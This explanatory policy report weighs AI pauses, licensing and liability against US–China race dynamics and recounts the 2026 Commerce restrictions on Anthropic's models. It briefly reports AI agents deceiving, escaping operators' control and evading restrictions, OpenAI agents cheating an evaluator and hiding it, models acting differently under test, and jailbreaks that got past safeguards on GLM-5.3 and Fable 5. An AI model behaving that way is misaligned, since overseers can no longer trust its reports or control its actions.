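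Even if imitation matters a lot, it would probably not slow a rival much at the start of a pause. A developer eight months behind still has eight months of published American progress to learn from. Suppose it keeps up full speed for six months, closing the gap to two months, and then drops to a quarter of that speed because there is little left to copy. After a year the American lead would be half a month, whereas a rival that never slowed would be four months ahead. The copying argument is therefore a better answer to the fear that China would overtake the United States than to the fear that the United States would lose its slack.

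*America First* mentions that American companies could avoid this by delaying public releases while continuing their internal work, which would give imitators less to copy and preserve the lead. But unreleased models can also do harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

### Chips, smuggling and relocation

A government can also lower r deliberately. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the United States has restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment since 2019 and to advanced AI chips since 2022, and in January 2025 it capped chip exports to most of the world. It has since withdrawn the caps, but they showed that it could use chips as leverage over other countries' AI development, including that of its allies.

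The leverage is large because China has no close substitute. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, concludes that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese labs, especially startups, have less capital as well as fewer chips.

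Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, is more favorable to slowing down but takes a similar view of the hardware. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this cannot make up for missing chips and memory, so a slowdown would not let China turn spare power into computing.

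Smuggling weakens the controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe how Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and how Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026. Chinese developers also had a legal way to use restricted chips, by renting them in data centers abroad. A Commerce rule of November 16 addressed that loophole.

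The rental rule is the closest thing to a test of whether new controls can slow China quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centers elsewhere in Asia have idle capacity. The same article says that Anthropic tightened its defenses against distillation in October. If these reports are right, r could fall below 1 in a pause that came with stricter enforcement. The reports don't show how far it would fall, because a delayed release is weak evidence about the speed of the research behind it. Meanwhile, DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which would make the controls less effective over time.

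Leakage, the movement of restricted AI work, chips, model weights or know-how to places where the restriction does not apply, could push r the other way. If American researchers and investors moved to a rival's projects during a pause, the rival could go faster than normal, as in the table's last row. The best available figures are about people. According to Qian, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American labs and have fewer chips for experiments.

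Those figures come from years when the most exciting work was in America. A pause would remove that attraction, so researchers might be readier to leave than the figures suggest. It is harder to judge whether companies would leave. A frontier developer that moved abroad would need a huge supply of chips there, and American export controls would let Washington block that supply. Building the data centers would also take time, so relocation is a small worry in a six-month pause but a bigger one in a pause with no end date. A developer could get around the pause more easily by staying in America and renting computing power overseas, as Chinese companies have done.

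### Whether China would respond in kind

A rival might also slow down by choice. If China is rushing partly because it fears American dominance, a halt in the United States would remove some of its reason to rush. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States instead gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks advocates of the race have not shown how a modest lead in models would become military domination.

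There is little evidence that a pause would persuade China to stop too. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026), and Beijing may well think the same. Earlier unilateral steps on weapons and pollution did sometimes lead to treaties, but an official should still not plan around an average of China's possible responses. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that China stops too, and otherwise it carries on at full speed. The expected lead after six months is 3.5 months, but the actual lead would be eight months if China stops and two if it doesn't. The pause therefore has to be acceptable even with a lead of only two months.

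Chip controls also conflict with signaling. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have already spoken publicly against "new historical injustices" in AI. A country that halts its own labs while cutting off a rival's chip supply lowers r by force, but the rival may reasonably see the two measures together as an attempt to hold it back.

### Whether the rival is the greater danger

The premise about a less careful developer has some support when the danger is misuse. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in August, within five months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. A competitor ran these tests, but the security firm Irregular also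 found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

This case also shows how a lead can help. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. With a two-month lead, they would have had less than half as much time.

The evidence on loss of control, by contrast, makes it hard to assume that the country in the lead is the safer one. By September, Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. But according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, there was no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operators' control on its own, whereas agents at American companies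 had. Z.ai also delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing. This does not prove that Chinese developers are more careful, because American models are more capable and American companies may disclose more.

A model that its developers cannot control is also a danger to the country that built it. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An American swarm would harm American companies too. Bauschard argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else that makes a country strong, there is no obvious reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

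A hypothetical example shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose that without a pause, American developers have a 95% chance of reaching the dangerous level first, and disaster follows 10% of the time if they do. If a rival is first, disaster follows 15% of the time. The total risk is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 15%, or about 10.3%. Now suppose that a pause cuts the risk of disaster when American developers are first from 10% to 6%, but raises the rival's chance of being first from 5% to 20%. The total risk falls to 7.8%. On these numbers, a pause is worthwhile unless it raises the rival's chance of being first above 47%.

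That counts only accidents. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that an authoritarian state must not get there first would count some outcomes as disasters even if the technology worked perfectly. If counting those outcomes raises the figure for a rival from 15% to 40%, the total is 11.5% without the pause and 12.8% with it, so the pause makes things worse. Two officials who agree about the lead and about r can therefore still disagree about whether to pause, because one fears Chinese power much more than the other.

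### When the slack is worth most

Opponents of an early pause are right that a government can use each month of lead only once. At r = 1, an eight-month lead allows at most eight months of halting in total. The case for saving those months is that later models will be more dangerous. But saving them helps only if the government can recognize the right moment and is able and willing to act in time.

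Qian doubts that Washington would be willing to use its lead over China to pause. She asked people there how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. If the only answer is "further", no lead will ever be long enough to justify a pause, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation. Mowshowitz thinks that America's lead is already larger than Amodei says and that Washington has other ways to slow China down. An official who wants to save the lead for later could at least write down now how long a lead would justify a pause and what finding about a model would trigger one.

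### Three kinds of state

The calculation applies directly only to states that host leading developers. For the United States, a short pause looks tolerable if its lead is close to eight months, even against a rival at full speed. The case for a pause of a year or more depends on r, for which the evidence is poor. China has no overall lead to lose, but a halt there would leave it further behind, so the same objection applies. Britain partly counts as a host because much of Google DeepMind's work happens there. A British pause on its own would face severe leakage, as Google could shift the work to its American offices.

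States that control part of the chip supply can change r for others. Taiwan has TSMC, the Netherlands has ASML, whose machines chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. If they joined an American effort and lowered r from 1 to 0.75, a six-month pause would shorten the lead by 4.5 months instead of six. Chips already installed would keep working, so the restrictions would have to start well before the pause. Acting without Washington is harder for these states, because their companies would lose sales, and cutting supplies to American developers would slow the leader and shrink the lead that proponents of the race argument want to protect.

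Most other governments can only restrict access to their own market. They have no lead to lose, so the race argument gives them little reason not to. They also have little effect on how fast anyone builds frontier models, unless their market is large enough or enough countries act together to change developers' plans. A license for products sold in Brazil, for example, could protect Brazilians from a badly designed service. It would not stop an attacker abroad who had downloaded GLM-5.3, and if it kept out the best American models, Brazilian defenders would have weaker tools against that attacker. These governments would do better to exempt defensive uses and coordinate their rules with one another.

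## Choosing between a license, a pause, and a pause until licenses exist

A government that accepts the risks of acting alone still has to choose an instrument. A license works only if somebody can test a model and tell whether it is safe enough. A pause is meant for when nobody can make that judgment, although people often treat it as a stricter license.

A 1937 drug scandal shows when a license can work and when a pause is needed. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving frontier models roughly as regulators approve aircraft, recounts how an American company sold a liquid strep medicine after checking only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The first laboratory to test it for toxicity found the poison. In 1938 Congress required evidence of safety before sale, and that rule could work because chemists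 already knew what to test for. If they had not known, the only safe rule would have been to ban sales of new medicines until they did.

Tests of frontier models are more reliable for some dangers than for others. Testers can learn a good deal about whether a model helps with a cyberattack, because the attack either works or doesn't. Loss of control is harder to test for, since a capable model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An official could reasonably decide that the tests are good enough to support a license when the concern is cyberattacks, but not when it is loss of control.

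| | License | Pause | Pause until licenses exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must know | Which models are dangerous | Which activities could produce a dangerous model | Which activities to stop now, and which models are dangerous later |
| How fast it can start | Slowly, because it needs staff, standards and tests | Quickly, once a law names the activities | Quickly |
| Cost in delayed benefits | Weeks or months for each model | All new models, for the whole pause | All new models until the regulator opens, then weeks or months for each |
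| How it fails | Dangerous models pass | Work moves elsewhere, or resumes with nothing learned | The regulator never opens |
| How easily a government can reverse it | One license at a time, though agencies tend to last | In a day, if anyone can show that it is safe to resume | It ends when the regulator opens |

### Licensing and its critics

Smith prefers licensing to liability because some harms are too severe for a rule that applies only after they happen. Amodei was late to reach a similar view, which he sets out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 he thought nobody understood the risks well enough to write good rules, so Anthropic backed laws that only required disclosure. He changed his mind because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. He now wants outside testers to assess every model above a computing threshold for the same four dangers that other proposals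 address, from biological weapons to automated AI research. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

Licensing lets safe models through after a short delay, while a pause blocks them too. The regulator's workload also looks manageable, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate. They doubted that the models of 2023 met that standard. The case for licensing is much stronger now that companies report, from their own evaluations, that their models can give meaningful help with biological weapons.

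Some critics consider licensing impractical. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio. His agency once traced a pirate station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expected free open models to make "pirate AI" just as easy to run. The comparison works for small models and for weights that are already public. But training a new frontier model takes a data center, which is much harder to hide, and requiring a license for release can stop the developer from making the weights public.

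Weak tests are a more serious practical problem. Even Smith called the science of evaluating AI immature, and Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades. He proposed starting with rough practices and revising them often. Drug regulation developed that way. The 1938 law gave officials only 60 days to reject a drug, and in 1962 Congress extended this to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness. But each of those laws followed a disaster, and a government cannot count on a second chance after losing control of an AI system.

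Tests also need groundwork. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for listing duties as if they didn't have to be done in order, and for leaving out the earlier steps that evaluations and audits depend on. A legislature can therefore pass a licensing law quickly and still be years from having a working license.

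The former FCC chairman also complained that licenses protect the companies that hold them. His agency oversaw more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, and he found that they came to serve the holders' business interests over the public's. Those licenses shut out competitors because two stations cannot share a frequency, but a government need not limit the number of AI licenses. Compliance costs are a bigger worry because they weigh more on a startup than on Google. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, and a high licensing threshold would exempt most of them.

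David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, suspects that the leading labs want this advantage. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow down on their own if their models scared them. If they refused, he wrote, their campaign was a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own benefit. He may be right about their motives, but a company that slows down alone can lose customers to rivals that don't, which is a reason to want a rule that covers them all. Common defenses against capture include in-house experts and "cooling-off" periods before officials can take jobs in the industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adds oversight boards and sunset clauses in case the state abuses its powers.

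That second danger appeared in the United States in 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that Trump's voluntary testing order created de facto licensing, in which companies wait for official approval although no law requires a license. Within weeks the government had restricted Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained that officials were deciding almost by feel and had imposed a near-total moratorium on new releases, according to Mail.ru's *Politico рассказало о тоске по Байдену в техногигантах США*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework by mid-October. Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that these problems are an argument for a statute with published criteria and deadlines.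 Amodei wants to limit the blocking power to the four dangers partly to prevent political favoritism.

The objection that licenses give false reassurance is harder to answer. Customers and officials will relax about any model that gets a license, including dangerous ones that pass. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own. The standard reply is that a regulator can keep watching after release and withdraw the license. That helps if a model's problems appear gradually and in public, but less so if officials have never practiced a shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that nobody should assume a system can be stopped until someone has used or tested the power to stop it.

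A license that covers only release also lets companies keep running their most capable models internally. In Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the commentator Andrew Curran observes that the June restrictions slowed releases but not training, so the gap between the models labs have and those the public can see would keep widening.

### Pausing and its critics

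Under a pause, officials judge activities, such as training above a set amount of computing power, rather than models. This appeals to people who think the tests of models are poor or time is short. At a November panel, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on frontier training (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning.

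How much a pause reduces risk depends on how people use the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab during the 18 months between an AI that automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at nearly everything. The model's inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the lab pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its research computing into safety, the risk falls to 15%. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by only about five percentage points, and one that begins after month 13 raises it. A pause needs no test to begin, but its benefit is uncertain because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

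A pause is blunt because it delays models that would help cure diseases along with models that would help cause epidemics. But existing models can stay on sale, so customers lose only the improvements. Even a harsher policy might take less from customers than one would guess. In the policy Gan finds to keep risk under a fixed monthly cap with the smallest loss to customers, the lab devotes all its computing power to safety for 7.5 months, serving no customers, and then resumes with a larger safety budget. Customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years, though they lose about half of the value they would have received in the first two.

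Timing matters more to developers. Willison (2026) quotes policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that labs depend on the few months before newer models push prices down, so every week of delay hurts them. His argument applies mainly to delays that affect one company at a time. If a pause stopped every frontier developer, today's best models would stay the best for longer, and their owners could keep charging for them.

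David Bellamy, whose institute puts its own model about six months behind the leaders, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). Whether he is right depends on what the law prohibits. Making every company stop where it is would preserve the leaders' advantage, but banning only models more powerful than today's best would let Bellamy's institute keep working until it catches up.

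A pause can also displace work instead of stopping it. Some would move abroad, and some would shift to whatever the law still allowed, such as improving algorithms or doing smaller training runs. On the same panel as Hendrycks, the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". That would be true if anyone could train a dangerous model on a few computers, but no one can yet. His objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, because better methods reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

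A pause can also create overhang, a build-up of computing power and methods that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who mostly feared AI, explains why hardly anyone there defended a simple six-month halt. Chips would keep improving, and developers would then make six months of progress at once, with little time to find and fix problems. In Gan's model, however, a lab that pauses early passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster and spends less time exposed at each one, so even a pause in which nobody learns anything lowers the risk slightly. The model assumes that moving faster does not make each stage more dangerous, an assumption that people who worry about overhang would reject.

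Ending a pause may be harder than starting it. To lift it safely, officials need evidence that the next models will be safe, and they paused because they lacked that evidence. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants a negotiated freeze with China until both governments can ensure that AI will not escape human control, but neither knows how to establish that. Companies would also press to restart because they would still owe money for computing infrastructure. An October opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to such infrastructure and cannot cancel about 80% of that. A fixed end date avoids an argument about when to lift the pause, but the pause could expire without producing any of the evidence officials need.

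### Tying the pause to a license

A pause until licenses exist gives officials time to develop the missing tests and set up the office that will use them. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose this kind of pause on advanced AI short of superintelligence. The article in Common Dreams proposes the same sequence for raising money. It calls for a moratorium on public share offerings by frontier developers, followed by a law that requires a federal license for such offerings. It also cites nuclear power, which Congress opened to private industry in 1954 only under license.

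Pausing until licenses exist gives the pause a way to end, and it also changes developers' incentives. Developers that can continue without a license benefit from a slow regulator. If they have to wait for licenses, they have a strong reason to lend the regulator staff and help it build tests, but the same pressure could lead it to open early and approve everything.

The opposite failure is a regulator that never issues a license. A legislature can refuse to fund it, a president can leave its posts empty, or a court can strike down its rules. Officials may also put off the first approval because people would blame them for a disaster but not for a delayed cure. The pause would then become a permanent ban that nobody had voted for. Lawmakers can prevent this by making the pause lapse on a set date, but then opponents of licensing need only stall until that date. Lawmakers therefore have to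 decide which failure would be worse.

A strict license can become a long pause even when the licensing office is operating. According to Gan's analysis, this is because a cap on risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain, whereas a fixed pause sets the delay but leaves the risk uncertain. In the same scenario, the cap delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

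Amodei's latest proposal is a small, repeated version of the combined option. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, mandate risk assessments and audits, and let the government block training or release. This would cover internal use, which a license for release does not. Its weakness is that the length of the wait does not depend on whether the tests are good enough to find problems.

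### Comparing expected losses

A small calculation shows which assumptions decide the choice. All its numbers are illustrative. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would do, s the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, q the share of the danger that a pause merely displaces, and c the cost of each month of delay. Then

license loss = p(1 − s)H + c × (months of review)

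pause loss = pqH + c × (months of pause).

If p = 5%, H = 1,000, s = 0.7, q = 0.1 and c = 1, the harm equals 1,000 months of delay. The loss under a license with a two-month review is then 17, with 15 from dangerous models that pass and 2 from delay. The loss under a 12-month pause is also 17, with 5 from displaced danger and 12 from delay. The loss from doing nothing is 50.

| What changes | License loss | Pause loss |
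|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 17 |
| Tests catch 50% instead of 70% | 27 | 17 |
| Pause displaces 30% instead of 10% | 17 | 27 |
| Chance of danger is 10% instead of 5% | 32 | 22 |
| Chance of danger is 1% instead of 5% | 5 | 13 |

The pause is better when pH(1 − s − q) is greater than the cost of the extra months, here 10. With p at 5%, s and q must add up to less than 0.8. If the harm is enormous, as it would be for human extinction, the cost of delay hardly matters, and the pause is better if the tests miss a larger share of the danger than the pause displaces.

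Both formulas understate the loss. The license formula assumes that the licensing office is already open. If half the danger arrives before it opens, tests that catch 70% of dangerous models afterwards prevent only 35% of the harm, and the loss from missed models rises from 15 to 32.5. The pause formula assumes that the danger stopped by a pause never returns. If the pause ends with nothing learned and no license in place, all of that danger returns and the total loss is 62, which is worse than doing nothing.

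The combined option lies between these extremes. Suppose today's tests catch 50% of dangerous models, and a 12-month pause raises that to 90% before a regulator opens with two-month reviews. The total loss is 23.5, with 5 from displaced danger, 4.5 from dangerous models that still pass and 14 from delay. Licensing immediately with today's tests would lose 27. Waiting is better than licensing immediately only if the improved tests catch at least 82% of dangerous models. If the regulator takes 36 months to open instead of 12, the loss rises to 47.5, which is almost as bad as doing nothing.

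A government should license if its tests catch most dangerous models and the licensing office can open before the danger arrives. It should pause if the tests would miss more danger than a halt would displace, the harm is large compared with what would be lost by waiting, and somebody has a plan for using the time. It should pause only until licenses exist if the tests will probably improve a lot within about a year and the legislature can be relied on to fund the regulator. If the danger is remote or the harm modest, neither a license nor a pause is worth the delay.

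### The case for liability or disclosure instead

Some critics would reject all three options. Sacks argues that developers already face massive product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers punish unpredictable products. On this view, the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful, even if officials don't know which models are dangerous. Developers don't have to wait for approval, and there is no licensing office to capture. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors insurance among the market-based options because it is a mature industry with experienced companies and its own well-understood rules. Disclosure is even cheaper, and it gives courts and insurers some of the facts they need. The former FCC chairman proposes a stricter alternative, in which a dedicated agency enforces standards for every AI provider but doesn't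 require a license.

In the calculation above, a rule that causes no delay would match the license and the pause if it prevented 66% of the danger. That is conceivable for many cyberattacks, where the victims can sue and the company can pay. It is much less likely for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A company worth $2 trillion that risks causing $20 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, and after human extinction there would be no one left to compensate. The article in Common Dreams makes the same point about insurance and compensation funds, which work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards.

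A government can combine liability with the other instruments. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei asks for regulation on top of existing liability and says that complying with AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits. This would also reduce the danger of false reassurance, since a developer would still have to pay damages if its carelessness led a licensed model to cause harm.

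## Finding the legal power to act

A government that wants to require a license or impose a pause needs a law that allows it. A new statute may take years, so officials who see a sudden danger will look first to the powers they already have. The Trump administration did this in June 2026, and Anthropic's best public model was unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks.

### Powers that American officials already have

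*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the statutes that might let the US government track and license frontier AI without new legislation. It concludes that these statutes together do not provide the authority for a licensing system, though several could support parts of one. The most promising include the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers.

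Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to steer industry toward military needs. Section 705 lets the president collect information from companies. The Biden administration used it from January 2024 to make developers report safety test results, but Trump ended that requirement on the first day of his second term. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement approved by the president. The memo suggests that AI companies could use this protection to agree on a pause or a common pace for training runs, so Section 708 may be the closest existing law comes to allowing an industry-wide slowdown.

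Title I of the Act goes further, letting the president prioritize defense contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the Commerce Department could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, which would effectively be a licensing system. But no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the pandemic, officials used the Act to get more masks and ventilators made, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models. In both cases the government wanted companies to provide more, and a court might object to using the same law to restrict them. The Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

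Export controls act faster. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, and showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Commerce can publish a rule for everyone or privately notify one company that certain dealings now need a license, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

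This power covers only foreign access, so Commerce cannot use it to stop a developer from training a model, running it internally with American staff or selling it to Americans. It also generally doesn't cover software that anyone can freely download. Commerce can therefore restrict a closed model with strong safeguards more easily than an open-weight model with none, even though the open-weight model poses the greater risk of misuse.

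The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A president could use it to cut foreign customers off from American cloud computing, but the Act is poorly suited to a danger that starts in a San Francisco laboratory. It also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs, another sign that judges may not read the Act broadly.

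### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. Developers could give officials access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered.

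Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. Section 3(c) of Trump's order rules that out by providing that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including Commerce's power to license exports.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable was released for general use with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected cyber defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any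 foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce's license requirement for foreign access was in effect a recall. The law firm Mayer Brown examined its legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation that lets it require a license when an item might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It stretched both powers, because it had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to the weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely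 is not an export, and in its letter it relied on a power over remote access that a pending bill would grant. No one had previously used these grounds to require a license for every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It later reported that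 all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test. They could not check the government's reasoning because Commerce had not published the letter or its reasons.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models.

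By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and computing power for their tests. A license might contain similar conditions, but these came out of a private negotiation with one company.

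Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the June 12 order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond what the export-control statute allows. But Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

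### OpenAI's preview and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but the company never received such a letter. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described the request as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The limited preview began on June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic. OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

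In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default" and said it had agreed because doing so seemed the best route to a wide release. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did not reach the company's threshold for critical cyber risk.

CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the models went on general release two days later. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed the phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself had spoken of a green light, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had made many changes during its talks with officials.

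The permanent framework was supposed to replace this improvisation. Officials finished it in early August and went over it with invited companies on August 4, but they did not plan to release it to anyone else, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, so the public did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who counted as a trusted partner. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right was asking for publication. Developers that cannot read the rules have to guess what tests their next models will face, while their largest competitors already know.

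### Whether this was licensing

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of the charge. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president set the standards for a new model, choose who sees it first and decide when the public can have it. The sanction against Anthropic also put pressure on every other company to comply with government requests. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just watched the government force a rival's models off the market. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime".

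The administration's defenders have a reasonable case for what it did in June. Officials believed that a model with exceptional hacking skills had a hole in its safeguards, and no statute gave them a better tool. According to Just Security, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. The restrictions lasted only 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI. Some secrecy is also sensible, since a developer could train its model to look harmless on a published test. Conner himself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

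This defense is weaker for August. By then, two months had passed and officials had written rules. They could have published the procedure while keeping the test questions secret. It is harder to say whether June and July were the start of a lasting system. No company is known to have refused a request, so nobody can be sure what would happen to one that did.

The arrangement lacked most of what makes a license fair, and on August 3 five senators asked for much of what was missing (U.S. Senate letter, 2026). No published standard defined when a jailbreak becomes a national security risk. Anthropic argued that the standard applied to Fable would halt nearly all new frontier releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Officials did not have to give detailed reasons, and a company that disagreed had no set way to present evidence or appeal. The 2018 export-control statute exempts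 Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, so a company can sue mainly on the grounds that an order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the statute.

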